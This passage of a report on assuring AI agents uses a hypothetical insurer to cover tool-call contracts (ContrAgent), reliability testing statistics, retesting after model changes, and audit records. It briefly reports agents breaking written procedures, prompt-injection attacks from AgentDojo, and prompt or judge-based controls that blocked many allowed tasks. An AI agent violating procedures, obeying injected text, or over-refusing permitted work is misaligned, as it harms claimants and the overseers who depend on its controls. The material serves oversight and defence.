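One response is to leave the model unspecified and specify the point where ordinary software starts to rely on its output. Schuler proposes a "seam contract" for this in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, a dissertation plan. Schuler has defined the framework and how to evaluate it, but has not yet built the software or reported results.

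A seam contract has four parts. In the insurer's case, a model might sort incoming claims before a rule-based program decides where to send them:

- The data format would contain the claim's category, the model's confidence, the time and the model version.
- A versioned set of rules might require a category from the current list, an assessment less than a day old and a confidence of at least 0.9.
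- A monitor would check each result against the rules and send failures to an employee.
- A log would record which rules applied and what the monitor found.

The contract makes the routing program's assumptions visible, which is useful even if the monitor can't check all of them. The monitor can compare a time with the clock, but it can't check from one claim whether the model is right nine times out of ten when it reports a confidence of 0.9. Suppose the old model was, but the new one is right only eight times out of ten. Every message would still pass the monitor, and twice as many claims at that confidence would go to the wrong department.

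Schuler recognises this problem and would require statistical evidence or wider testing when an unchanged format might hide changed errors. The contracts are meant to reduce testing by letting engineers find which components depend on a change and retest only those. Schuler plans to measure how many faults escape this narrower retesting, which will matter more than whether the contracts are easy to write.

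### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

The insurer could also accept that its model will sometimes fail and use a probabilistic contract, in which the guarantee holds with a stated probability whenever the assumption holds. Test runs can support such a guarantee. As Damera and colleagues point out, testing cannot prove that a component always meets its contract, but it can put an upper bound on how often the component is likely to fail under the conditions tested.

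*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine such guarantees. Its main example is a care-home robot whose three layers of checks cover its instructions, surroundings and movements. The same arithmetic works for two of the insurer's agents.

Suppose one agent extracts the details of a claim and another writes the reply. Let *E* mean that the details are right and *R* that the reply is right. The insurer estimates (the numbers are invented) that

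Pr(*E*) = 0.98 and Pr(*R*) = 0.95

Out of 100 claims, the first agent fails on two and the second on five. In the worst case these are seven different claims, so

Pr(*E* and *R*) ≥ 0.98 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.93

This lower limit holds however the failures are related. If both agents tend to fail on the same difficult claims, the true figure could be as high as 0.95. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.931, but that is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one agent's failure does not change the other's chance of failing.

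The insurer can get a more precise answer by measuring the second agent only on claims that the first one handled correctly. If it then writes a correct reply 96% of the time,

Pr(*E* and *R*) = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*R* | *E*) = 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 0.941

This doesn't assume independence either, because the second number is already conditional on the first agent's success. However, the 96% has to be measured by testing the second agent on the first agent's real output, rather than on neat, hand-written claim details.

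Independence matters much more when one agent checks another. Suppose the first agent gets 2% of claims wrong, the checker makes a mistake on 5%, and an error reaches the customer only when both fail. If their failures are independent, errors reach the customer on 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of claims. If the checker always fails on the claims that the first agent got wrong, the figure is 2%, or 20 times as many. Two agents running on the same model could easily fail on the same claims. Bensalem and colleagues note that using different models only partly solves this, because leading models learn from much of the same data.

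Estimating the probabilities is harder than combining them. Each step in an agent's session depends on the steps before it, so standard formulas that treat observations as independent don't apply directly. Bensalem and colleagues list this among their open problems. They also say that the structure of the contracts carries over after a model change, but that somebody has to estimate the probabilities again. With a probabilistic contract, the insurer therefore has a clear list of what to measure but still has to take the measurements.

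### Contracts on the sequence of tool calls

Tool calls are easier to specify than text, as the gateway's refund rule shows. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that uses this advantage to check each call against all the agent's earlier actions in the session.

Suppose the insurer requires a policy check before any refund. In ContrAgent's notation, the rule is

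(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

Here U means "until" and G means "always". The formula means that either the agent makes no refund until it has run the check, or it never makes a refund. ContrAgent turns the rule into a small program that tracks whether the check has happened. If the agent looks up a customer and then requests a refund, ContrAgent blocks the request and returns a message such as "call check_policy first". If the agent runs the check and repeats the request, the refund goes through. The formula requires only that the agent ran the check, so the insurer would need a second condition to ensure the check succeeded.

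Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on simulated customer service in seven settings, including a bank and a hotel, with 40 tasks in each. The first column below covers tasks the written procedure allowed, and the second covers tasks it prohibited.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Prohibited tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
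| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model stopped most prohibited tasks, but they also blocked many allowed ones. ContrAgent avoided this because its rules were exact. Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent started from, so an independent test would be valuable.

When the researchers switched to a weaker model, the prompt stopped only 45% of prohibited tasks, while ContrAgent's restrictions carried over unchanged and still stopped 98%. However, ContrAgent completed only 68% of allowed tasks, down from 90%.

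The rules protect only against what somebody thought to write down. The researchers also replayed 5,435 recorded sessions in which agents had broken a procedure, and ContrAgent detected about three quarters of the violations. They attribute nearly all the misses to gaps in the rules rather than mistakes in applying them. In a separate replay of AgentDojo attacks, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call. Some only changed what the agent told the user.

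ContrAgent can also require a later action, such as a confirmation after every refund. FORGE, the system that tracks which data influenced an agent's actions, can't express this requirement. But a duty to act is harder to enforce than a prohibition. ContrAgent can remind the agent about the confirmation and record a violation if the session ends without one, but it can't make the model output the confirmation call.

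### What a platform can guarantee

A platform can guarantee a property if ordinary software enforces it regardless of the model's output. Most prohibitions on tool calls can be enforced this way. The guarantee still depends on the software being correct and on every call passing through it. Properties that depend on the model choosing the right action or words can only be estimated from its behaviour, and a new model needs a new estimate.

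| What the insurer wants | How it can know | After a model change |
|---|---|---|
| No refunds above $200 in total without approval | The gateway blocks the call | Still holds |
| No refund before a policy check | A tool-call contract blocks the call | Still holds |
| A confirmation after every refund | The platform sends it automatically | Still holds |
| Nine claims in ten resolved without help | Measured on a sample of claims | Needs a new measurement |
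| A fair explanation of each refusal | People grade a sample of letters | Needs a new sample |

The confirmation is in the guaranteed part of the table only because the platform sends it. If the insurer left the sending to the agent, it would have to measure how often the agent did it. The same design could help with the BNY agent's settlement dates. The agent could leave a blank in its draft, and ordinary software could fill it with the date from the transfer's record. The model could then no longer mistype the date. It might still choose the wrong transfer, and a sentence elsewhere in the draft could still contradict the date.

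## Testing the approved configurations, and testing again after a change

The gateway can stop the insurer's agent from refunding too much, but no software rule can stop it from telling a claimant that she isn't covered when she is. To learn how often that happens, the insurer has to run the agent on claims and check its replies. The number of runs it needs depends on how rare the mistake has to be.

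### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the insurer will accept this mistake on fewer than one claim in 1,000. Let *p* be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The insurer wants a clean result to be unlikely if the agent is really as bad as *p* = 0.001, so it sets a limit of 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

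*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001, that is 2,995 runs without a failure. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of one in 100 needs 299 clean runs, and a limit of one in 10,000 needs 29,956.

The insurer could then claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, meaning that an agent that fails on one claim in 1,000 would pass the test only one time in 20. The probability that this particular agent is good enough isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

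Testing all 30 configurations this way takes 89,850 runs. But if all 30 were exactly at the limit, one or two would probably pass by luck. For all 30 claims to hold together with 95% confidence, the insurer can divide the 5% among them:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05 / 30) / ln(0.999)

That gives 6,394 runs for each configuration and 191,820 in total. The method works even if the configurations' results are related, as they probably are when ten configurations share a model.

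A rule that permits no failures also rejects many good configurations. A configuration that fails on one claim in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 47% chance of failing at least once in 6,394 runs. If all 30 configurations were that good, the chance of 30 clean results would be about one in 200 million. The insurer should therefore decide in advance what happens after a failure. It could permit one failure in a longer test, which raises the number of runs for a single configuration from 2,995 to about 4,740. It shouldn't restart the test until it gets a clean result, because a configuration with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

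Checking whether a new version has halved a rare error takes even more runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between two failure rates. With 520 test prompts, a clean result barely distinguishes a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. By the same formula, the insurer would need 4,602 clean runs to shift those odds by a factor of ten.

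### What the calculation assumes

Independence is the easiest condition to break by accident. Suppose the insurer runs the agent 30 times on each of 100 old claims. That makes 3,000 runs, but if the agent nearly always gives the same answer to the same claim, they contain little more information than one run per claim. If the agent makes no errors on the 100 claims, the insurer can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%, a limit 30 times higher than the one it wanted to establish.

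In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give other reasons why failures cluster. A program may corrupt its own memory in one run and then fail in the next, or several difficult inputs may arrive together. They show that assuming test results are independent can make a reliability claim too optimistic, and that in some cases a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, possibly because a long perfect record may result only from the tests being too alike.

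The test claims also have to resemble the claims the agent will handle. Suppose 1% of claims come with a lawyer's letter, and the agent gets one in 20 of those wrong and makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is one in 2,000, so it meets the limit. If disputes after a storm raise the share with lawyers' letters to 10%, the failure rate rises to one in 200, even though nobody has changed the configuration. The insurer could test claims with lawyers' letters separately, but showing that the agent meets the limit on them would take another 2,995 runs.

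With this many runs, another model will usually judge which ones failed, and people will check a sample. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that its measured failure rates were particularly sensitive to where the judging model drew the line between two labels. If the judge misses half of the failures, the insurer needs 5,990 clean runs instead of 2,995 to support the same claim. The insurer can estimate how many failures the judge misses by including replies with known mistakes in the set being judged.

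Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody is trying to make the agent fail, but an attacker will look for a letter that works and send it again. Testing for this requires attacks, and Kaur shows that one good attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary runs. In an invented example, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attempt then shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean runs in the comparison between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system would not help tell them apart. The insurer will rarely know both rates, but it can check that its attacks are able to succeed by trying them on a deliberately weakened agent.

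### Covering pairs and triples

A random sample of claims may never include some unusual combinations. Combinatorial testing chooses tests so that every pair of settings, or every triple, occurs at least once. Its main support comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which studied software failures between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures, and that progressively fewer involved three or more. In NIST's example, a program fails only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. Testing every pair of values would reveal that fault without testing every combination of all the inputs.

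Suppose the insurer wants to vary the model, the kind of claim, the sender and the format of the letter, with three values for each. There are 3^4 = 81 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | Model | Claim | Sender | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Home | Customer | Email |
| 2 | A | Car | Lawyer | Photo |
| 3 | A | Travel | Broker | Scan |
| 4 | B | Home | Lawyer | Scan |
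| 5 | B | Car | Broker | Email |
| 6 | B | Travel | Customer | Photo |
| 7 | C | Home | Broker | Photo |
| 8 | C | Car | Customer | Scan |
| 9 | C | Travel | Lawyer | Email |

If model B always misreads scanned documents, tests 4 and 8 give different results and the fault is easy to find. But if model C fails only on photographed letters about travel claims, all nine tests pass, because none of them combines those three values. The nine tests in the table cover all 54 possible pairs of values but only 36 of the 108 possible triples, and covering every triple would take 27 tests.

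Studies of ordinary software suggest how many more faults tests find as they cover larger combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) summarises earlier work in which tests of all pairs could detect over 70% of faults and tests of all triples about 90%. Another study found that six-way tests could detect nearly all of them. But testing only pairs can miss serious faults. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* describes a medical device that failed only when four conditions were true at once: it had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

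NIST calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect. NIST's Kuhn was more cautious in an early summary of six studies, calling the data "certainly not conclusive".

### Whether this works for learned components

The pattern may not carry over to models. A bug in ordinary software often comes from a condition that a programmer wrote, and the program usually fails whenever that condition holds, but a model has no such written conditions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) also points out that faults in machine learning may not be reproducible, even with exhaustive testing. One successful run of each test in the table would therefore be weak evidence.

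The most direct evidence comes from *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which tested four models that answer questions about pictures. Wan and Wang damaged each picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, at four strengths each. They ran all 400 combinations of picture and question damage for every question, so they could check what a smaller test would have missed.

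For the two best models, both from the Qwen family, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed every test with one kind of damage failed under at least one combination of damage. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed, so an average score would have looked excellent despite these weaknesses. The failures were also concentrated, with two or more failures on a question about five times as common as they would have been if failures were independent. This is a good reason to test many different claims instead of repeating a few.

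Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations for each question:

| How they chose the 25 tests | Share of vulnerable questions found, Qwen models |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| To cover every pair of settings | 53–57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65–68% |
| Where other models had failed | 80% |

Covering pairs did better than choosing at random but missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions. The failures often depended on the exact kind and strength of both sorts of damage, which a pair can't capture. These percentages count questions rather than faults in code, so they can't be compared directly with the 70% from ordinary software. The models were also small (at most 8 billion parameters), and the experiment varied their inputs rather than their tools or permissions. Even so, the experiment gives the insurer little reason to rely on pairs alone. It is also a good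 reason to keep the test results of models the insurer has replaced.

Evidence about the parts of an agent is more encouraging but less relevant to rare failures. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts, including tools, memory and a step in which the model reviews its own work. On one set of questions, adding up the separate effects of the parts explained about 92% of the variation in average scores, and a formula that also included the effects of pairs of parts predicted new combinations less well. But the effects didn't carry over from one model to another. Adding the review step to an agent with tools lowered a small Llama model's score and raised a larger one's, although Liu ran the larger model only once.

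Combinations can affect safety too. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested two additions to office agents, called "skills" and "meta". In two of the harness-model combinations, "meta" reduced the unsafe actions that "skills" had caused. Removing "meta" as unnecessary could therefore make an agent less safe, even if its skills and tools stayed the same.

In slides for a US nuclear regulator's workshop, NIST researchers Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak wrote that essential methods for conventional high-assurance systems don't apply to many autonomous components. They listed empirical studies as planned. *TestifAI* (2026) says that combinatorial methods for deep learning have aimed to cover varied inputs, without predicting how combinations change a model's behaviour.

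The insurer can still use combinatorial testing to find faults in its gateway and tools, and to cover unusual combinations such as a lawyer's photographed letter about a travel claim. But it should keep these tests separate from the 6,394 runs, because they deliberately include too many unusual cases to represent ordinary work. It also shouldn't use pairwise coverage to decide which of the 30 configurations to skip. Covering every pair of model, bundle and permission level takes at least 15 configurations, so this would save at most half the work and leave the skipped configurations untested.

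### What a change reopens

After a part changes, the insurer first has to find the configurations that contain it. Hsu and colleagues want platforms to track which configurations contain which parts, so that updating one tool voids only the assessments that relied on it. They call this change impact mapping.

| What changes | Configurations reopened | Runs at 6,394 each |
|---|---|---|
| One tool bundle | 3 × 2 = 6 | 38,364 |
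| One model | 5 × 2 = 10 | 63,940 |
| One permission level | 3 × 5 = 15 | 95,910 |
| The shared harness | 30 | 191,820 |

Even when only six of the 30 configurations are reopened, each still needs 6,394 runs, because the insurer's claim covers all 30 together. The list of reopened configurations may also be too short, because a change to a drafting agent can affect a payments agent that acts on its summaries.

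The insurer could handle a change in this order:

1. Record the exact old and new versions, and keep the old one ready to use.
2. List the affected configurations and any agents that use their output.
3. Test the gateway's rules and the tools' contracts as ordinary software.
4. Run the new version on cases that the old one handled correctly and on cases that earlier updates broke.
5. Run a fresh random sample of claims, large enough for the failure rate the insurer wants to claim.
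6. Release the new version in stages, with a written condition for switching back.

The fourth step comes before the fifth because it is cheaper and is often sufficient to reject a bad update. The cost of the fifth varies enormously. Bhardwaj (2026) ran 7,605 tests of agents in *AgentAssay* for $227, or about three cents each. At that price, the 63,940 runs for a new model would cost about $1,900. But Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent task on a leading model costs $5 to $15, and at that price the same runs would cost about $320,000 to $960,000. An insurer whose agents are expensive to run will want to know when it can run fewer tests.

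### Full retests and cheaper ones

A full retest repeats all the runs for every reopened configuration. It depends least on judgement about what the change might affect. This makes it suitable for a new model, because nobody can tell from the version number which behaviours have changed.

Targeted retesting concentrates on the cases most likely to fail. In Wan and Wang's experiment, choosing cases from the record of other models' failures was especially useful for very small tests. With ten combinations per question, this method found about 70% of the vulnerable questions, compared with about 30% when they started with the strongest damage. When they replaced the older Qwen model with the newer one, the newer model failed under at least one condition on 78 of the 385 questions that the old one had answered correctly under every condition. Rerunning only the undamaged pictures and questions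 would have caught just ten of those 78. Another 32 first failed with one kind of damage, and 36 failed only with a combination.

Stopping a test once the evidence is strong enough can also save runs. Bhardwaj reports that checking the evidence after each run reduced the number of runs by 78% in a test of Bhardwaj's own tool. Early stopping works best when the new version is clearly worse or clearly fine. A test can stop at the first failure, but showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 still takes at least 2,995 clean runs.

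In a side-by-side trial, the old and new versions receive the same real claims, but the insurer uses only the old version's replies. The real claims provide a representative workload, and comparing the replies saves reviewers' time. If the two versions agree on 2,940 of 3,000 claims, reviewers can read the 60 disagreements and a small sample of the rest, in case both versions made the same mistake. The new version mustn't make real payments, so the platform has to simulate its refund tool. After a simulated refund, the new version's session may no longer match what really happened, which makes the comparison less useful.

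A staged release sends a small share of real work to the new version and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an insurer's agent handles 10,000 claims a day, and the insurer sends 1% of them to the new version. If that version fails on one claim in 100, the insurer has a 63% chance of seeing a failure on the first day, provided somebody checks the replies. If it fails on one in 1,000, the chance is below 10%, and raising it to 95% takes 2,995 claims, or 30 days. The failures affect real customers, so a staged release makes more sense after other tests than instead of them.

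Hsu and colleagues include staged release and rollback (returning to the previous version) among the controls a platform should have. The insurer needs to restore the whole previous configuration, because engineers may have rewritten the instructions or a tool description to suit the new model. Rollback can't undo a letter already sent or a payment already made. It also doesn't remove notes the new version wrote, which the old version may then read.

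Several kinds of evidence could justify a smaller test. If engineers rewrite a tool to make it faster, they can replay recorded calls through both versions. If the results, errors and descriptions are identical, the model receives the same input as before, and a short test of the agent is probably enough. If engineers change a gateway rule, they need to test the rule and run the agent enough times to see what it does when the new rule refuses a call. Schuler would permit narrower retesting only when the assumptions in the contract are unchanged, or when engineers have recorded the changes and traced them to every dependent part.

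A good record with the old version can also help. Salako and Zhao describe work by Littlewood and colleagues on how an assessor can use a previous system's record when there is evidence that its replacement is "no worse". The insurer would need that evidence first, and the regressions in the previous section show why a higher average score isn't enough. The insurer's own retesting history would be a better basis. If it had run both targeted and full retests for several updates, and the full retests had found nothing extra, it could reasonably begin to rely on targeted retests for similar updates.

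The insurer can also make a weaker claim, about the average failure rate of a new model's ten configurations. If it spreads 3,000 clean runs evenly over them, it can claim that the average is below one in 1,000. Each configuration then has 300 runs, which only support a claim that its own failure rate is below one in 100. This may be enough for ten agents that draft internal notes, but the average could be low even if one configuration that writes to claimants fails too often.

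### Retirement, silent changes and withdrawal

The insurer's suppliers decide when to retire a model. If each of its three models lasts about a year, replacing them will mean retesting all 30 configurations every year, even if the insurer changes nothing itself. Suppliers usually publish retirement dates in their documentation. The platform's owner should copy these dates into the approved list and check them regularly, including the cloud service's dates, which may differ from the developer's.

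Whether the notice is long enough depends mostly on how long people's work takes. Suppose each run takes four minutes and the insurer can run 50 at once. The 63,940 runs for a new model then take three and a half days. If employees check one reply in 20, at three minutes each, two of them need two weeks. Approving the model takes another two weeks and the first stage of release takes a month, which brings the total to about 62 days. With 60 days' notice, the insurer would be late even if every test passed and nobody had to rewrite a prompt. With six months' notice, it would have time to fix problems and test again. It can gain time by choosing and testing a successor before the supplier announces a date.

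Bhardwaj describes a company whose agent sends 93% of support requests to the right team on Monday but 71% on Wednesday, after a supplier has updated the model without telling anyone. Bhardwaj says such changes happen daily but doesn't identify a real case. Repeating a fixed set of questions, as Boettcher suggests, would easily catch a change that large. With 100 test requests a day, the number of mistakes would rise from about seven to 29. But the test would usually miss a rise in a rare error from one in 1,000 requests to one in 200, because it would still find no errors on about six days out of ten.

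Comparing how the agent works can reveal more than counting mistakes. Bhardwaj's tool summarises each run by features such as which tools the agent used and how it structured its output. In Bhardwaj's experiments, comparing these features had an 86% chance of detecting a change that pass-or-fail results never detected. A different pattern isn't necessarily worse, so an alarm should start a retest rather than an automatic rollback. Hsu and colleagues also suggest letting every assessment expire after a set number of days unless someone renews it using fresh evidence.

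Sudden withdrawal is harder to handle because the old version is no longer available as a fallback. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 lasted about 18 days. On the schedule above, an insurer that began looking for a replacement on the first day would still have been testing when the suspension ended.

An insurer that has tested all 30 configurations still has 20 if it loses one model, and each bundle and permission level still works with the other two models. The models should come from different suppliers, since one dispute or security problem could affect everything a supplier sells. The insurer also needs enough capacity with the other suppliers to handle the extra work, and should occasionally send some real claims to the backup to check that the switch works.

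If the insurer has no tested backup, it could approve another model for a narrower job. Testing ten configurations 299 times each takes 2,990 runs, or about four hours at the same speed. If every run is clean, the results support a limit of one failure in 100 for each configuration. That limit might be acceptable for drafts that an employee reads before sending, while the payment tools stay switched off. When the original model returns, the insurer should test it as a new model unless it can confirm that the supplier has restored the same version with the same safeguards.

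## Recording what ran and auditing the platform

In 1995, the US National Computer Security Center gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 a C2 security rating, which meant, among other things, that users had to log in individually and the system could record what each one did. The evaluators had examined one version, with one set of updates, on a computer without a network connection. The rating was accurate, but many customers bought Windows NT to use on a network, which the rating didn't cover. In 1999, a later version got a C2 rating that included networking.

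The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the American ratings, kept the rule that a certificate covers only the configuration examined. A maker that changes a certified product can submit an analysis of the change's effects. The certifying body may extend the certificate if the change is minor, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

This rule is hard to apply when the platform selects an agent's tools separately for each session, because a certificate for one session may not describe the next. An auditor needs a claim that covers all the sessions and a record of each one to check the claim against.

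### The Platform Baseline Profile

Hsu and colleagues call their document for a single agent an Agent Reliability Profile. The platform gets a separate one, the Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any session can do. They state the ceiling in words, but it is easier to see what would break it in symbols. For every session *s*:

*T*(*s*) ≤ *T*max

*A*(*s*) ⊆ *A*max

*D*(*s*) ⊆ *D*auth(*s*)

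*T*(*s*) is how much the agent can do without a person, and it may exceed the maximum only through a stated approval step. *A*(*s*) is the set of action classes available to the session, such as drafting or moving funds. *D*(*s*) is the data the session can reach, which must be limited to what someone authorised for that session. The platform must keep an unalterable record of these limits for each session.

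A platform needs six properties to carry such a Profile, and Hsu and colleagues use the same six as targets for testing. The tests below are examples for the hypothetical insurer.

| Required property | What an auditor might try |
|---|---|
| Software enforces a maximum autonomy level, with a defined approval step for exceeding it | Set up an agent that pays refunds of any size without asking |
| The registry of skills and tools is closed and versioned, with standards for admission | Start a session with an unregistered tool |
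| The platform settles what each session may use and records it permanently | List the tools of ten past sessions from the record alone |
| Software keeps each session within its authorised data | Request a second customer's file from an open session |
| The platform keeps its technical components under version control | Find out who last changed the gateway's rules, and restore the old ones in a test copy |
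| The platform tracks which agents depend on which components | Update one tool and compare the voided assessments with the agents that use it |

Because the claim covers every session, a single counterexample refutes it, whereas the earlier tests of failure rates allowed for some errors. No number of clean sessions can prove that the ceiling always holds. Hsu and colleagues therefore base the assurance on how engineers designed and built the control plane, and use attacks on individual sessions to try to disprove the claim. The insurer therefore needs to read the code that hands out credentials as well as run tests. Their paper leaves open how to run such tests across a large fleet of agents.

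Each agent on the platform has its own Profile, which names the platform's Profile and its version. The platform's controls then count as part of the agent's controls. Suppose the refund agent's Profile relies on the platform to limit each session to one customer's records, and a tester gets a marketing agent to open two customers' records in one session. Every agent's Profile relies on the control that failed, so all of the Profiles are void until someone repairs the control and tests it again, even though nobody has seen the refund agent do anything wrong.

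The inheritance also helps expose shared faults. If an engineer creates a credential template that grants too much access, every agent built from it has the same problem. Hsu and colleagues warn that this could go unnoticed if each agent has a separate Profile.

A material change to the underlying platform also voids every agent's Profile, unlike an update to one tool. The insurer would therefore benefit from releasing tool updates separately from changes to the control plane.

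The strict rule gives the insurer a reason to avoid finding counterexamples, since a single one could suspend every agent. It also gives the insurer a reason to set a generous ceiling. If the ceiling lets every session move funds and read all customer records, the claim will be easy to uphold but nearly worthless. Anyone relying on the Profile should therefore read the ceiling before the test results.

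### The claim about one agent

For an individual agent, Hsu and colleagues write the scope of the claim as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*D* is the deployment, meaning the configuration, its owner and the time it was in force. *T* is the autonomy tier, *O* is the setting in which the agent should work, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and *C* is the set of controls around the agent.

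There are five autonomy tiers. A T0 agent only reads or suggests, and a T1 agent helps with single actions that a person starts. At T2, a person approves every material action in a longer task. At T3, the agent handles the whole task but asks for help in defined cases. A T4 agent acts without approval inside fixed limits and must reach a safe state by itself if something goes wrong.

The insurer's refund agent pays up to $200 alone and asks an employee about larger amounts, which makes it T3. The rest of its claim might look like this:

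| Element | The insurer's entry | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | T3, with refunds above $200 in total going to an employee | Employees approve the larger refunds within seconds and never change or reject one |
| *O* | Complaints about duplicate premiums from home and car customers | The agent carries on when a letter turns out to be about an injury |
| *A*⁺ | Read, analyse, draft, refer to a person, write case notes, move funds | The agent's credential allows another class of action |
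| *A*⁻ | Close cases, contact customers, place holds, file with regulators, change access, create other agents | A test session manages to do one of these |
| *C* | The gateway's refund rule, payment only to the account on file, access to one customer's records, a log of every call | One of these controls is missing from the running system |

"Move funds" is in the permitted set because the action classes can't express an amount. The $200 limit is in *C* instead. If someone removed the gateway's rule, the list of permitted actions would stay the same, but the agent could pay out far more. An auditor who compared only the action lists of two agents could therefore misjudge which is more dangerous.

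Writing the *O* entry will take the insurer some work. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in finance, but the only ones for insurance are claims handling and underwriting. The researchers expect institutions to write their own descriptions.

The claim about *T* is the hardest to check because it depends on what employees do. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally showing reviewers a harmless but wrong proposal, which the platform blocks if they approve it. If the insurer includes 20 refunds with the wrong amount and employees approve 15, their review isn't much of a check. Hsu and colleagues want safeguards against using these tests to punish staff, and acknowledge that nobody has yet established what catch rate is good enough.

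### Who produced the evidence

A signed Profile may be based on anything from a policy document to an outside test, so each one includes its level of evidence. An asserted Profile, the lowest level, is based on the insurer's own documents and settings. A named owner signs it, but nobody runs the agent. For a validated Profile, the insurer tests the agent in its own environment. For a verified Profile, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests and signs a report.

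Each part of the claim has its own level, from 1 (asserted) to 3 (verified), and the lowest becomes the overall level. Suppose an outside firm has verified the refund agent's actions and controls, the insurer has tested the autonomy tier, and nobody has tested whether the agent stops when a complaint falls outside its domain:

min(2, 1, 3, 3) = 1

The Profile as a whole is only asserted, no matter how good the evidence about the credentials is. The separate levels remain visible, so a reader can see that an outsider tested the payment controls.

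A platform makes this cheaper. The insurer could pay an independent assessor to verify the platform once, and let the control plane generate asserted Profiles for the agents on it. The insurer could then spend the rest of its testing budget on riskier agents, such as the one that pays refunds.

All of this is a proposal in a working draft and has not yet been tried. The draft leaves open who would qualify as an independent assessor and which conflicts of interest would disqualify a firm.

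### What a session record must hold

Months after a refund, an auditor may want to know which model handled it and what else the agent could have done. Hsu and colleagues call the list of skills, tools, data and permissions that a session received its resolved manifest. For the refund agent, an invented record might begin like this:

```
session      004417, started 2026-11-18 09:14:02
user         employee 311
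agent        refund-agent 2.3, owner: billing team
model        anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0
harness      5.1.0, instructions sha256:9c1e...
environment  live, image sha256:40ab...
tools        get_payments 1.4, issue_refund 2.0, add_note 1.1
credential   refunds-one-customer, customer 88213
rules        gateway policy 37
platform     baseline profile 6, ceiling T3
```

The `sha256` entries are hashes that identify the exact instructions and software package. The insurer also has to keep the full text of the instructions and policy 37, because an auditor can't recover it from a hash or a version number.

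The rest of the record should contain:

- every input to the model and every output, with the model's name for each call in case a router switched models;
- every tool call, with its arguments, its result, the gateway's decision and the rule behind it;
- every approval, with the employee's name, what the screen showed, how long the employee took and any changes;
- any notes from earlier sessions that the agent read, and any it wrote.

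The manifest has to list all the tools the session received, including any the agent never called. A log of calls would show no payments whether the agent had a payment tool and didn't use it or had no payment tool at all, but only a session without the tool would satisfy a ceiling that rules out payments.

The record needs to name both the employee and the agent because either name alone can mislead. If the payment system logs only "refund-agent", nobody can tell which employee made the request. Podala Narasimha recommends giving the agent a token that carries both identities, so that the system receiving the request can log them too. The same design links the request, model calls, tool calls and approvals in a single trace, so an auditor doesn't have to match them by time.

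An auditor can use this record to reconstruct the configuration but may not be able to reproduce the reply, since a model can answer the same input differently the second time, so the insurer has to keep the output. A manifest can also be wrong, like the read-only policy whose credential allowed writing, so an auditor still has to test which records `refunds-one-customer` can reach. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether records of what ran can reliably show which permissions and safeguards were in effect.

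Complete records also contain a lot of private information, such as bank details and medical letters. The insurer can store this material separately with tighter access and put only its hash in the main log. It should add a long random value before hashing, because someone could otherwise guess a short entry, such as a date of birth, and check the guess against the hash. When the insurer has to delete a letter, it can delete the random value too and leave the rest of the log intact.

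### Detecting an altered record

The gateway should write the audit trail under an account the agent can't use. Podala Narasimha lists the audit trail as a possible target for attackers, and an administrator who approved a bad refund may also want to change it.

A hash chain makes changes visible. Let *r*ᵢ be the *i*-th entry in the log, *H* a hash function and ‖ the joining of two pieces of text. The platform calculates

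*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

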